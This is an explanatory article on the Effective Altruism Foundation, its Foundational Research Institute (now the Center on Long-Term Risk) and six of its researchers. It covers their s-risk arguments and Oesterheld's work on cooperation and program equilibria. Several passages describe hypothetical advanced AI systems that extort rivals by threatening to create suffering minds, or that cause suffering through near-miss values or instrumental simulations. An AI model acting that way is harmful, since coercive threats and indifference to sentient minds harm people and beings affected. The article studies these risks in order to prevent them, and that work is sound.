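# Researchers of the Effective Altruism Foundation: Gloor, Althaus, Baumann, Oesterheld, Daniel and Sotala

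## The foundation, its research institute and the six researchers

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) was a German-Swiss charity. Its small research group, the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), studied how to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale. In March 2020 the group became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), and it still works in London under that name. Lukas Gloor, David Althaus, Tobias Baumann, Caspar Oesterheld, Max Daniel and Kaj Sotala all worked there in its earlier years. Their work covered moral philosophy and mathematics, and some of them later turned to history and surveys.

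Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to benefit others as much as possible. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) coordinated the movement in the German-speaking countries for some years. The foundation's charter committed it to improving the lives of "as many sentient beings as extensively as possible", which includes animals. EAF ran projects on farm animals, wild animals and global poverty before focusing on the distant future.

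### Three terms

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give reducing suffering special priority over creating happiness. For example, a health ministry might have to choose between curing a hundred people of cluster headaches, which are among the most painful conditions known, and paying for a festival that makes a million contented people slightly happier. Someone who simply adds up happiness and subtracts suffering might choose the festival if the million small gains came to more, but someone with a suffering-focused view would still cure the headaches. The institute sets out a fairly moderate version in Center on Long-Term Risk's *About us*, saying that large amounts of happiness cannot "easily" outweigh suffering, especially extreme suffering. The word "easily" leaves room for trade-offs, and the institute adds that other values count too and that it wants to cooperate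 with people who hold them.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. An engineered virus that killed everyone would be a clear example of the first kind. The second kind covers disasters that leave survivors. In *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of the podcast Bio(un)ethical about how to reason about such threats, the hosts likewise include those that would "drastically curtail humanity's future".

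An s-risk (short for "suffering risk") is a risk of severe suffering on a cosmic scale, far exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. For example, an advanced AI system in a dispute over resources might threaten to create trillions of digital minds in agony unless a rival system, built to prevent suffering, gives way. If the rival refuses, the first system might carry out the threat. In its plans for 2020, the Effective Altruism Foundation judged that threats against altruistic values, by powerful AI agents or by people with AI's help, may be among the largest sources of expected suffering (suffering weighted by its probability). It named malevolence and accident as other routes to an s-risk. A description of FRI on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, includes animals and "potential digital sentience" among the possible victims, though whether a digital mind could feel anything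 remains an open question.

S-risks and existential risks overlap but are not the same. Extinction by itself is not an s-risk, because it leaves nobody to suffer. A future in which people thrive while vast numbers of other minds suffer might be an s-risk without looking like an existential catastrophe. Daniel nevertheless placed s-risks within the older category of existential risks in a 2017 talk to a wider audience, "S-risks: Why they are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them". The difference matters in practice because someone whose priority is keeping humanity alive can rank a project quite differently from someone whose priority is preventing astronomical suffering.

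### Founders and early money

FRI began in July 2013, before EAF had taken its final form. On 11 July, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, Brian Tomasik opened a Facebook poll about a name for a new organisation that would study future suffering. Tomasik was then a software engineer on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and had been posting essays on utilitarianism and suffering on his website since 2006. He left Microsoft that October to concentrate on research.

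At least three people could be called co-founders of the institute. Tomasik writes in his curriculum vitae that he cofounded FRI, raised its entire budget for 2015 and hired its first full-time employee. The institute's page, Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team*, lists Jonas Vollmer, who has degrees in medicine and economics, as a co-founder in 2013 and a former Co-Executive Director. An older version of the page lists Lucius Caviola, a moral psychologist, as a co-founder of both the institute and EAF. CLR doesn't call Tomasik a founder on either version, but lists him as an adviser. The main evidence that he was a co-founder is therefore his own account, though the naming poll supports it. Tomasik and Vollmer seem to have had different roles. Tomasik wrote, raised money and recruited, while Vollmer went on to run the organisation until 2020, when he left to manage a group of grant-making funds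 at the Centre for Effective Altruism.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency*, volunteers did all of FRI's work in 2013 and it had no expenses. In 2014 it spent $28,422. Two Basel associations supported it in those years: GBS Switzerland, a local chapter of a German foundation, and Effective Altruism Switzerland. GBS Switzerland handed all its activities and funds to EAF in November 2015, and Effective Altruism Switzerland dissolved a month later. CLR writes that it began as a project of EAF, which is reasonable but slightly imprecise, because it treats these associations and the later foundation as one continuous organisation.

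Research quickly became a higher priority within the Effective Altruism Foundation, according to the charity's figures. In 2015 EAF and its two predecessors spent roughly 1.12 million Swiss francs, of which 72,261, or 6.5 percent, went to FRI. Grants made up nearly two thirds of the total, and the other spending went to outreach, an animal-advocacy project (Sentience Politics) and Raising for Effective Giving, which solicited donations from professional poker players. A year later EAF had 877,918 francs in donations that it could divide among its projects as it chose, and it gave almost exactly half, 438,622 francs, to FRI. The board said that it weighed donors' preferences, each project's effectiveness and how much more money each could use.

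### Why EAF and FRI changed their names

By the end of 2018, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) had handed its community-building work to other groups, but it said it was still substantially uncertain about its strategic goals. It also reported that, until that year, people working on s-risks and people working on existential risks had collaborated little, despite similar philosophical views and a common interest in AI, and that the institute's work had received less engagement than it could have. EAF asked for feedback and concluded that it should do less public moral advocacy and more research.

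In 2019 EAF worked with Nick Beckstead of the Open Philanthropy Project, a large American grant-maker, on guidelines for writing about the long-term future. EAF's half asked authors with a pessimistic view of the future to write about it with more nuance and to anticipate misreadings, partly so that anyone who came to care about s-risks through their writing would share EAF's cooperative approach and its "commitment against violence". Beckstead's half encouraged other authors to give s-risks the attention they deserve. Some people in the movement objected that the guidelines had circulated privately. EAF then published them and conceded that it should have done so sooner and sought feedback more systematically.

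In the same year, EAF received a two-year, $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy and moved its headquarters from Berlin to London, where it hoped to recruit more easily and be near researchers in Oxford. It also hired Jesse Clifton, a doctoral student in statistics and the main author of a new research agenda on cooperation and conflict among advanced AI systems. EAF had not entirely stopped its older work, and a ballot initiative it launched in Zurich raised the city's development aid budget from $3 million to $8 million a year. Neither of the existing names covered much of this work.

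On 6 March 2020 the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) announced that FRI would take that name and that the EAF brand would disappear from public use. The EAF name described a coordinating role that the foundation had given up, and after the move to Britain people could easily confuse it with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Staff and outsiders found the name "Foundational Research Institute" "confusing and grandiose" for such a small group, and Britain restricts the use of the word "institute". The name also suggested a body that mainly produced academic papers, but FRI also made grants, held workshops and advised people on careers.

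The staff and friends of the institute went through more than 600 ideas for a name. They kept "suffering" out of it and put the word in the tagline and mission statement instead, because academics tended to associate it with direct charity or activism. The institute openly explained this choice, which can be read as tact or as dilution, in its announcement. Its goal did not change, since the same text describes its strategy as building a research community to reduce s-risks.

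Legal entities kept the EAF name for a few more years. CLR became an independent British charity at the end of 2021. In CLR's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024), the trustees say that the Swiss foundation chose to cease operations in 2024 and passed donations on to CLR. According to a notice from the Effective Altruism Foundation, which lists Althaus as president, formal liquidation began on 16 December 2024. CLR spent about £2.3 million on its charitable work that year, compared with $28,422 in 2014.

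### The six researchers

Of the six, only Oesterheld has both a first and a last year listed on CLR's own team page. For the others, the evidence of employment is indirect and comes from dated publications, grants and later biographies.

| Researcher | Post and years at EAF, FRI or CLR | Main subject there | Next step or later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukas Gloor | Published with FRI in 2016; fund manager on grants from 2018 to 2020. Employment dates not found in the sources consulted | Ethics of suffering and what it implies for priorities | Essays on metaethics |
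| David Althaus | Published with FRI in 2016; later president of EAF's board. Employment dates not found in the sources consulted | S-risks as a neglected priority | Research on malevolence and ideological fanaticism |
| Tobias Baumann | Published with FRI in 2018. Employment dates not found in the sources consulted | Ways to deflect threats | Co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering |
| Caspar Oesterheld | Researcher, 2016–2018 | Decision theory and cooperation | Doctoral study in computer science |
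| Max Daniel | Ran the institute; introduced s-risks in a talk in June 2017. Exact dates not found in the sources consulted | Leadership; explaining s-risks to a wider audience | Research Scholars Programme, Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford |
| Kaj Sotala | Associate researcher in 2018; had left by January 2020. Start date not found in the sources consulted | S-risks from advanced AI | Independent research on models of the mind |

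The evidence for some of these entries is thin. The earliest record for Gloor and Althaus is a paper they wrote together, "Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering: A Neglected Priority", which FRI published in September 2016. The earliest for Baumann is a piece on threats from February 2018. All three may have arrived earlier. The EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, has an encyclopedia entry titled *Center on Long-Term Risk* that lists further essays by Gloor and Althaus up to 2020. It also lists essays by outsiders and at least one critic of the institute, so being listed there doesn't show that someone worked for the institute.

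Sotala's arrival at FRI is harder to date. The Timelines Wiki entry for July 2015 records a grant to him from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on AI safety, and adds that he "is at FRI". But Issa Rice, who wrote the first version of the timeline, was consulting its sources in early 2018, when Sotala did work at FRI. The present tense may well describe 2018, so the entry is not reliable evidence that he arrived in 2015.

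Daniel describes his jobs at EAF, which included running what is now CLR, as his first inspired by effective altruism. He then moved to Oxford. According to Coefficient Giving's *Max Daniel*, he joined that organisation, formerly Open Philanthropy, in November 2022. Baumann founded a research centre with Magnus Vinding, according to Sentientism's *Tobias Baumann*. His biography at the Center for Reducing Suffering mentions earlier work as a quantitative trader and research at University College London, but not FRI.

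### Ties that remain

As of November 2026, Daniel and Baumann are two of CLR's six trustees. Daniel joined the board on 13 September 2021 and Baumann on 1 December 2021. The trustees are unpaid, have full control over how the charity uses its funds, and delegate only the daily business to managers. Daniel writes that he does not endorse the institute's suffering-focused ethics. He works for Coefficient Giving, which CLR names among its institutional funders. Oesterheld is an adviser to CLR, alongside Tomasik and Vollmer, and mentors the students and young researchers who come there each summer.

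Baumann is also a manager of the CLR Fund, a pool of donations from which the Center on Long-Term Risk supports outside researchers. The fund's public record, *CLR Fund*, lists him as a fund manager on all 26 grants first paid between June 2022 and March 2026. The managers decide by simple majority. Most of the sums are small, a few thousand pounds for a research project or the fees for a master's degree.

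Two of the six have received money from this fund. The fund awarded Sotala €45,000 in January 2020 to continue his work on multi-agent models of mind, which treat a single mind as a collection of interacting parts. The managers thought the work was only indirectly relevant to s-risks, so they considered a grant more suitable than employment. Oesterheld received $100,000 in two equal parts towards his doctorate, so that he could spend more time on research and travel to collaborators.

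The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has two streams of its own research in 2026, which it described in its summer update. In the first, the team runs experiments on how personality traits that a language model acquires in training carry over to new situations, and it has recently narrowed this work to malevolent personas. The second concerns safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how delegates will bargain that leave every party at least as well off as without the change, however the bargaining would have gone. Two of the six researchers did earlier work related to both streams. In 2020 Althaus and Baumann wrote about malevolent people in power, and in 2018 Baumann proposed that an AI system adopt a "surrogate goal", a harmless extra aim that an opponent would target with its threats.

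## Philosophical arguments about astronomical suffering

The case for preventing astronomical suffering depends partly on a moral question, how much weight suffering deserves compared with happiness. It also depends on empirical estimates of how much of each the future will contain and how far anyone can change it. Althaus, Gloor, Daniel, Sotala and Baumann built most of this case between 2016 and 2022. They had no examples of astronomical suffering to observe, so they reasoned from moral views, history and guesses about future technology.

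### Survival and the quality of the future

Althaus and Gloor began their 2016 article by objecting that people who worried about the distant future usually used "existential risk" to mean extinction, which left out how good or bad a surviving civilisation would be. They asked readers to imagine a future with 10^35 happy individuals and an event that adds 10^25 unhappy ones. There would still be ten billion happy individuals for every unhappy one, so humanity would have reached nearly all of its potential. They therefore counted the event as an s-risk but not an existential risk.

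They compared work to prevent extinction to buying lottery tickets for possible futures. A few tickets win a future almost everyone would call a utopia. Many others bring great happiness mixed with serious suffering, and the worst bring suffering on an unprecedented scale. Someone who cares mainly about suffering has more reason to remove the worst tickets than to buy more. They were not arguing for extinction, and they urged readers to cooperate with people who want humanity to survive.

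They also thought many of their colleagues were too optimistic. Some prominent effective altruists had told them that the future would contain a million times as much happiness as suffering. Althaus and Gloor accepted that happiness would probably exceed suffering, if one weighs the two equally, but thought such an extreme ratio needed far more evidence than anyone had. They suspected wishful thinking, because working towards a utopia is more pleasant than contemplating a catastrophe.

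Their main argument about probability was that an s-risk could arise in many ways. If there were twenty independent routes, each with a 1 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be about 18 percent. People tend to underestimate such combined probabilities. But if each route had a one-in-a-million chance, the combined chance would be only 0.002 percent, so the argument depends on the probabilities assumed.

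Althaus and Gloor also argued that s-risks are easier to influence than utopia, because utopia requires getting nearly everything right, while preventing s-risks requires only avoiding the worst outcomes. This is in tension with the argument about many routes, because more numerous and varied routes to astronomical suffering make it more likely to occur but also reduce what any single safeguard will achieve.

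### Suffering that nobody intends

Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, presented the case to a conference audience in Boston that was new to the idea. He argued that even if s-risks are the worst risks, it doesn't follow that preventing them is the best thing to do. Working on them would make no sense if they had no chance of happening or if nobody could do anything about them. It also matters how many people are already working on a problem.

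Daniel thought that suffering on a cosmic scale could occur without anyone wanting it, contrary to what many people assume. He considered such an intention very unlikely and thought it accounted for only a tiny part of the danger. The first artificial minds able to suffer might be unable to communicate in written language, so their makers could hurt vast numbers of them without noticing.

Suffering could also be a means to some unrelated goal. Daniel used a standard example from AI safety, a superintelligent system whose only aim is to make paperclips. Such a system might simulate populations of sentient minds to estimate whether aliens will interfere with production. It might also build worker programs that learn from something like pain, as people learn not to touch a hot plate.

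The remaining cause of astronomical suffering that Daniel described was conflict. Agents competing for the same resources may hurt others to gain an advantage, even if everyone involved dislikes suffering. He cited factory farming and most wars as examples of large-scale suffering without evil intent. Factory farming is the better example, because people have deliberately inflicted some of the worst suffering in wars.

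Daniel expected his audience to think of Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that one should obey religious commands even if God probably doesn't exist, because hell would be so bad. He replied that Pascal had no good reason to think one kind of hell more likely than another, whereas worries about s-risks rest on scientific theories and on technologies that researchers already expect for other reasons. He concluded that s-risks are "not much more unlikely" than extinction caused by AI, and that anyone who worries only about extinction has the burden of proof.

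The reply to Pascal is good, but the comparison with extinction seems hasty. An AI system could kill everyone whether or not machines can feel, while most of Daniel's examples also require artificial minds that suffer. If there were a 5 percent chance that such minds are possible, those scenarios would be at most one-twentieth as likely as the arrival of the AI systems they depend on. Gloor later argued that such a low figure is hard to justify, because most philosophers of mind think digital sentience is possible, and that even 5 percent would matter a great deal with stakes this large.

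### Superintelligence as cause and cure

In June 2016, Gloor had already sorted the AI scenarios into three groups in *Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016). In the first, the builders get exactly the AI they want but have bad aims. Religious fundamentalists might want to punish sinners, for instance, or the builders might give every living person, including psychopaths, a galaxy to rule without restrictions. In the second, "near misses", well-meaning builders make a mistake. They might try to specify good lives for human-like creatures, get the conditions wrong, and end up with an AI that fills the universe with miserable ones. In the third, an AI outside anyone's control might create suffering as a side effect of its research, its wars or its workforce.

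This last case led Gloor to suggest that an AI with a more modest goal might produce more suffering. An AI that turns all available matter into paperclips has little to spare for simulations, but one that only has to protect a single paperclip could devote whole galaxies to research and defence.

As a remedy, Gloor proposed research on "fail-safe" design, which aims to make failures less terrible as well as less likely. Engineers might give an AI a simple backup goal that takes over if its main goal fails certain safety checks. Gloor did not have a working design, and he admitted that people with different values would have to agree on the checks and that the backup would have to take over at the right moment.

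Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, developed these ideas in a journal article. They separated three outcomes that people often run together:

- In an astronomical suffering outcome, a fraction of a huge population suffers so badly that the total exceeds all suffering in Earth's history.
- In a net suffering outcome, people with mostly unhappy lives outnumber people with mostly happy lives at some point in time.
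- In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the unhappy outnumber the happy across everyone who will ever live.

These distinctions matter because moral theories treat the outcomes differently. A classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, might accept either of the first two if it were necessary for greater happiness elsewhere or later, but would want to avoid the last under all circumstances.

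A superintelligence with humane values and enough power could prevent some bad futures that could arise without one. Sotala and Gloor took one example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined an economy of human minds copied onto computers and working without rest. Nobody knows whether happy minds would be the most productive. If anxious ones were more productive, competition could fill the world with them even though nobody wanted that result.

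The same power could cause suffering if the AI's values were slightly wrong. Sotala and Gloor noted that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "lascivious" dreams. An AI that learned its values from human history might adopt similar values and rank them above relieving pain.

Sotala and Gloor also reported evidence against their case. One study found that people in the slums of Calcutta were more satisfied with their lives than outsiders might expect. Sotala and Gloor replied that it had mainly measured satisfaction, which differs from the absence of negative feelings. The researcher Carl Shulman had argued that if civilisations use some of their resources to produce as much pleasure or pain as possible, even a weak preference for pleasure could make happiness outweigh suffering overall. Sotala and Gloor accepted that this argument makes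 net suffering less likely, but noted that a world able to mass-produce pain could still produce an astronomical amount of it, for instance to extort those who care about suffering.

As safeguards, Sotala and Gloor recommended ordinary alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and research on how suffering arises in brains and algorithms. They also relayed a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, never to give an AI a complete description of what humans value. If an AI had such a description, a single flipped sign could make it pursue the exact opposite. Without the complete description, a flipped sign would not make the AI pursue anything worse than death. Sotala and Gloor saw a related danger in giving an AI the backup goal of reducing suffering, since a rival AI could create suffering to extort concessions.

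### How values change priorities

Alignment research could increase suffering through near misses, in which AI comes close to human values without quite reaching them. Gloor discussed this possibility in a later essay on what he called downside-focused views. On these moral views, given the facts, people should mainly make bad outcomes less likely, whereas on upside-focused views they should mainly make very good outcomes more likely. He judged alignment work roughly neutral or slightly positive on downside-focused views if nobody pays attention to the worst failures, and strongly positive if researchers do.

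Gloor was more doubtful about preventing extinction by other means. Drawing largely on the opinions of others, he estimated that a nuclear or biological catastrophe would have at least an 80 percent chance of only delaying the settlement of space. Preventing all such catastrophes would therefore make space settlement, with its risks and benefits, perhaps 10 to 20 percent more likely. He thought such prevention work was unpromising and possibly harmful from a downside-focused perspective. But he opposed any attempt to increase extinction risk, and argued that people with different values should look for work that benefits both sides.

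Althaus (2018), in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, described the same disagreement using two ratios. A person's N-ratio is the moral weight they give to reducing bad things, such as suffering, compared with increasing good things, such as happiness. Their E-ratio is the amount of good they expect in the future compared with the amount of bad. Someone can worry about s-risks because they give great weight to reducing suffering (a high N-ratio) or because they are pessimistic about the future (a low E-ratio).

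The arithmetic is simple. Let B be the amount of suffering expected if humanity survives. The expected happiness is then E × B, and the suffering counts N times as heavily, so the value of the future is:

(E × B) − (N × B) = (E − N) × B

Suppose E is 100. For someone with an N of 10, the future is worth 90B, which favours securing it. For someone with an N of 1,000, it is worth −900B, which favours preventing suffering.

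Even if humanity's survival has positive value, preventing suffering may be the better priority. Suppose humanity will probably survive anyway, and compare one more percentage point of survival with preventing 1 percent of the expected suffering. With an N of 10, the extra survival is worth 0.9B and the prevention 0.1B, so survival is the better priority unless prevention is at least nine times easier. With an N of 60, survival is worth 0.4B and prevention 0.6B. Someone with an N of 60 should be glad that humanity has a future but still work on preventing suffering, if both tasks are equally hard.

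Althaus proposed to estimate the ratio N by asking people, for example, how many people would have to live in a utopia before they would create it, if 100 others had to suffer extremely. An answer of 10,000 suggests a ratio of 100 to 1. He warned that there are probably no objective units of happiness or suffering, and that answers would change with the wording and the kind of suffering. Some people have no finite ratio for the worst cases. Baumann wrote that he would not accept a day of drowning in lava in exchange for any length of bliss, though his answer might differ for a minute.

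### Baumann's types of s-risk

Vivid examples can seem likelier than they are, which was a weakness of the earlier lists of scenarios. In *A typology of s-risks*, Baumann (2018) tried to reduce this bias by covering many scenarios briefly and grouping them by cause. Incidental s-risks are by-products of other activities, as when the cheapest way to produce meat is to keep animals in misery. Agential s-risks come from people or machines that intend harm, out of sadism, hatred or revenge, or as a threat. Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent, and would include wild animals suffering on many planets. Baumann worried least about natural s-risks, because astronomers have found no sign of life elsewhere. He also thought his examples might cover only a small fraction of s-risks, with the rest still unknown.

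If most of the danger is unknown, it makes sense to look for conditions that would make many scenarios worse. Baumann called these risk factors in an article also available as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks*. He borrowed the idea from disaster planning, where weak government makes an earthquake more damaging. The simplest factor is technology powerful enough to create astronomical suffering. In the typology, he also named powerful people with malevolent personalities, a factor he and Althaus examined in a separate essay.

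Baumann brought this work together in a short book, *Avoiding the Worst* (2022). According to *New book on s-risks*, he wrote it mainly for effective altruists concerned with the long-term future. Rozas writes in *Review of the book* that Baumann argued that suffering matters equally whenever it occurs and that most individuals who will ever live are still to come. Baumann's suggestions included better political institutions, safer AI and persuading people to care about all sentient beings, though he cautioned that such persuasion could backfire if it provoked conflict.

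Rozas, a philosopher at the University of Santiago de Compostela, mostly agreed but questioned Baumann's definition of s-risks. If trillions of people led wonderful lives apart from a few minutes of mild discomfort, their total discomfort might be astronomical, and the definition would count that as an s-risk. Daniel's definition avoids this problem because it requires the suffering to be severe.

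### Too unlikely, too remote or too hard?

Apart from moral disagreement, Baumann thought the most likely reasons work on s-risks might be a mistake were that they could be too improbable, or too far away for anyone to influence now. He believed neither, but said he might change his mind.

The Center for Reducing Suffering answers the objection that s-risks are improbable by arguing that many unlikely scenarios can add up, that each underlying assumption is plausible, and that factory farming is a smaller-scale precedent. Factory farming is real evidence that profitable technology and moral indifference can together cause enormous suffering. It is weak evidence about scale, and Baumann noted in his typology that it falls several orders of magnitude short of an s-risk.

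Rozas reports that in the book Baumann put the probability of s-risks at one in a thousand or more. Baumann multiplied such a probability by the enormous badness of the outcome and concluded that preventing s-risks is among the most important priorities. But nobody has measured this probability, and there are no other advanced civilisations whose histories could be used to estimate it. If the true figure were one in a billion, the expected harm would be a million times smaller.

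Arguments of this kind can show that an s-risk is possible, which conditions would make it more likely, and what someone with a given N should do if a given E is correct. Without measured probabilities, they cannot show that this E is correct, or that preventing s-risks does more good than preventing extinction.

One could reply that the exact probability hardly matters because the stakes are so high. Rozas calls this the problem of fanaticism, since any probability above zero would then be enough if the outcome were bad enough. The reply would also undermine Daniel's answer to Pascal, which depended on s-risks being reasonably likely. Rozas's solution is to also count smaller, more probable disasters as s-risks.

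Some people object that the problem of suffering is remote, and that humanity should first make sure it survives and leave the problem to wiser descendants. Gloor replied that wise and compassionate descendants would prevent most of the suffering anyway, so the danger lies in futures where such people never gain control. In those futures, it may be too late to act if we wait. His reply is persuasive if a lasting change, such as handing control to a superintelligence, could happen soon. But it doesn't show that the effects of present efforts would last, and Baumann conceded in his book that later actors might cancel them out. He thought early work in a neglected field was still likely to be effective, but the fact that few people have worked on a problem doesn't show that working on it would help.

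According to Baumann, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks s-risks seem harder to make progress on than alignment, though Christiano was also somewhat enthusiastic about the work. Sotala and Gloor partly agree in practice, since general alignment research is one of their recommendations. They add that it seems much easier to give an AI goals that rule out terrible futures than goals that capture everything people value. Daniel gave a toy example of a measure aimed only at s-risks, an AI that shuts down after 1,000 years. It might still kill everyone, but it could not cause suffering for millions of years.

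Knutsson (2025) points out in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction* that reducing one risk can increase another. The choice between them then depends heavily on values. Baumann guessed that someone with his factual beliefs but the values of William MacAskill, a philosopher and leading effective altruist, would probably not make s-risks a top priority.

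### Three later careers

Baumann and Vinding set up the Center for Reducing Suffering in 2020, and Baumann answered questions about it on the EA Forum that year. He wanted to start a lasting research project on reducing suffering, inside and outside universities, and admitted that the centre had no procedure for measuring its impact. He also wrote that "x-risk vs s-risk" was "perhaps a false dichotomy". He thought there were far more ways to improve the long-term future than those two labels suggested, and that people should look for ones that are good according to many views.

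Gloor turned to metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether any of them are true independently of what people think. He is a moral anti-realist and thinks that questions such as how much happiness makes up for a given amount of suffering have no uniquely correct answer. On this view, there would be no correct N for Althaus to discover with his survey. In the notes to his essay on downside-focused views, Gloor had already suggested that moral philosophy should instead set limits on what people may do, especially when they create new minds, and otherwise leave existing people to shape the future according to their goals.

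These life goals can extend well beyond a person's own happiness. Someone may want to achieve something, live meaningfully or improve the world, and may want to keep living for that reason even through great suffering. Gloor thinks others should respect such a wish. But he denies that the wish makes it good to create a similar life, because an engineer could design artificial beings that always prefer to stay conscious while in constant agony. This distinction lets him give suffering priority and still object to extinction, which would defeat the goals of people who want humanity to continue.

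Daniel, a CLR trustee who does not share its suffering-focused ethics, moved furthest from the institute's original position. He joined the first cohort of the Research Scholars Programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and later helped run it. He also chaired the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to projects that support the movement, and was chief of staff for MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. At Open Philanthropy, he led the evaluation of Wytham Abbey, an events venue, and recommended that the funder stop funding it and that the owner sell it. He now works on special projects related to short AI timelines at Open Philanthropy. He has written that some ways of reducing human extinction risk are "robustly positive", but that particular attempts can fail or do harm.

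## Oesterheld's mathematics of cooperation

Caspar Oesterheld studied how agents with different goals can avoid outcomes that all of them dislike. This mattered to the Foundational Research Institute (FRI) because conflict can lead to s-risks. He worked on agents who can never communicate, computer programs that can read each other's code, and delegates who bargain for someone else. His conclusions follow from explicit assumptions, so most disagreement is about whether those assumptions hold outside the models.

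### Cooperation without contact

People usually cooperate because they expect something in return. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) argued that it can also make sense to promote the values of beings so far away that neither side will ever learn what the other did.

Oesterheld started from a game by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and must answer C or D without talking to each other. Answering C gives each of the other 19 players $2, while answering D earns the player $5. Each player gets $38 if everyone answers C and $5 if everyone answers D. A player earns $5 more by answering D, whatever the others do. But Hofstadter chose players who reason alike, so a player who reasons her way to C can expect many of the others to do the same. Hofstadter called this kind of cooperation superrationality.

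Evidential decision theory supports answering C. It recommends the act whose choice would indicate the best outcome, and answering C indicates that the other 19 players are more likely to do the same. Causal decision theory supports D because it considers only an act's effects.

Oesterheld combined superrationality with the hypothesis that the universe is vast, perhaps infinite. Such a universe would probably contain many beings who reason as we do but want different things. For example, someone who cares only about reducing suffering might live where little suffering remains, while someone who cares only about art lives among great art and much suffering. Each could promote the other's values with little loss to their own.

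Suppose there are two such agents, A and B. A selfish act produces 10 units of value by the agent's own standards and 0 by the other's. A cooperative act produces 7 by each. Let p be the probability that B cooperates if A cooperates, and q the probability that B cooperates if A is selfish. The expected value by A's standards is:

- if A cooperates: 7 + 7p
- if A is selfish: 10 + 7q

Cooperation is better for A if 7(p − q) is more than 3, so A's cooperation must raise the probability that B cooperates by more than 3/7, or about 43 percentage points. If A and B always choose alike, cooperation yields 14 and selfishness 10. If their choices are unrelated, A loses 3 by cooperating.

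The argument also requires that both agents care what happens in distant places and can roughly guess what the other values.

### The causal objection

A causal decision theorist would reply that A cannot affect B. Whatever B does, A gets 3 more by being selfish, and it seems irrational to give that up for the sake of good news.

A medical example illustrates the objection. Suppose people who chew gum often die of throat abscesses, but only because a certain gene causes both the abscesses and a desire for gum. Among people with the gene, 89 percent of chewers die, compared with 99 percent of non-chewers. Among people without it, the figures are 8 and 11 percent. Chewing gum is bad news because it suggests that one has the gene, but it lowers the risk of death with or without the gene, so avoiding gum to avoid the bad news is a mistake.

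Oesterheld replied that the correlation between similar reasoners comes from two minds working through the same problem in the same way, not from a gene that affects both a choice and a disease. Some decision theories therefore recommend both chewing the gum and cooperating. He also argued that evidential decision theory may itself recommend chewing the gum. If the gene works by causing a craving, someone who decides after studying the statistics learns little about her genes from her decision.

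His most persuasive case is a game against exact copies of oneself. If the copies are deterministic and in identical situations, they must all make the same choice, so either everyone cooperates or nobody does. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still hold that a choice should be judged by its effects. Oesterheld reported a survey in which about 30 percent of professional philosophers took the causal side in Newcomb's problem and about 20 percent took the other.

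In Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both yields $1,000 more, but people who take only the closed box usually become millionaires.

Someone who accepts causal decision theory might still want to cooperate with future copies. If she knew that a machine would copy her tonight, she could commit today to cooperating tomorrow, which would cause her copies to cooperate. But the commitment would not extend to distant strangers who already exist.

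### How strong is the correlation?

A stranger in another galaxy is probably not 43 percentage points more likely to cooperate if we do. Oesterheld replied that a large universe makes up for weak correlations. Even if 99.99 percent of agents are unaffected by this reasoning, a billion others might each be 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate if we do, so we could expect 10 million more of them to cooperate.

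Large numbers help less than this suggests, because some of those agents share our values. Suppose A and B each stand for a million agents, and A's cooperation makes every other agent 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate. About 10,000 more agents with each set of values then cooperate. A gains 70,000 from those with B's values and loses 30,000 from those with A's own, so cooperation is better. If A's choice raised the probability by only 0.4 points for agents with B's values, the gain would be 28,000, less than the loss, and cooperation would be a mistake. In a large population the correlation with agents who have other values can be tiny, but cooperation is better only if that correlation is more than 3/7 of the correlation with agents who share one's own values.

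Oesterheld considered whether we correlate only with near-copies, who would mostly share our values. He doubted it, because agents with very different goals can use the same decision theory, but he conceded that there is no agreed way to calculate such correlations. He also thought negative correlations, where our cooperation makes others more selfish, were unlikely to matter much, because many agents in a large group can all be strongly positively correlated with each other but not strongly negatively correlated.

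Knowing more about the other players can make cooperation harder. In one of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker who is almost never wrong tells you that 18 of the other 19 players in Hofstadter's game will answer D. Your own answer is then no longer evidence about theirs. We usually know a good deal about the people we deal with, so he thought superrationality had few implications on Earth.

He recommended promoting ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, and making sure that future AI systems reason well about decision theory. Researchers now call the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists further work on it up to 2025 but says it is not currently a research priority for the institute.

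### Programs that simulate each other

Two AI systems might be able to read each other's code, which would give them much better evidence about each other than strangers in different galaxies have. Game theorists study this with program games, in which each player submits a program that takes the other's program as input and chooses an action.

In a simple game, each player can either give the other $3 (cooperate) or take $1 (defect). Two people choosing directly would both defect and get $1 each. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that each could instead submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy and defects otherwise. Neither player can then gain by switching to a different program, so the pair is an equilibrium. But if the two programs differed by even one space, both would defect.

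A more natural program would run the opponent's program and copy its action, but if both players submit it, each program runs the other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this by having the program cooperate without running a simulation with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates what the opponent's program does against it and copies the result.

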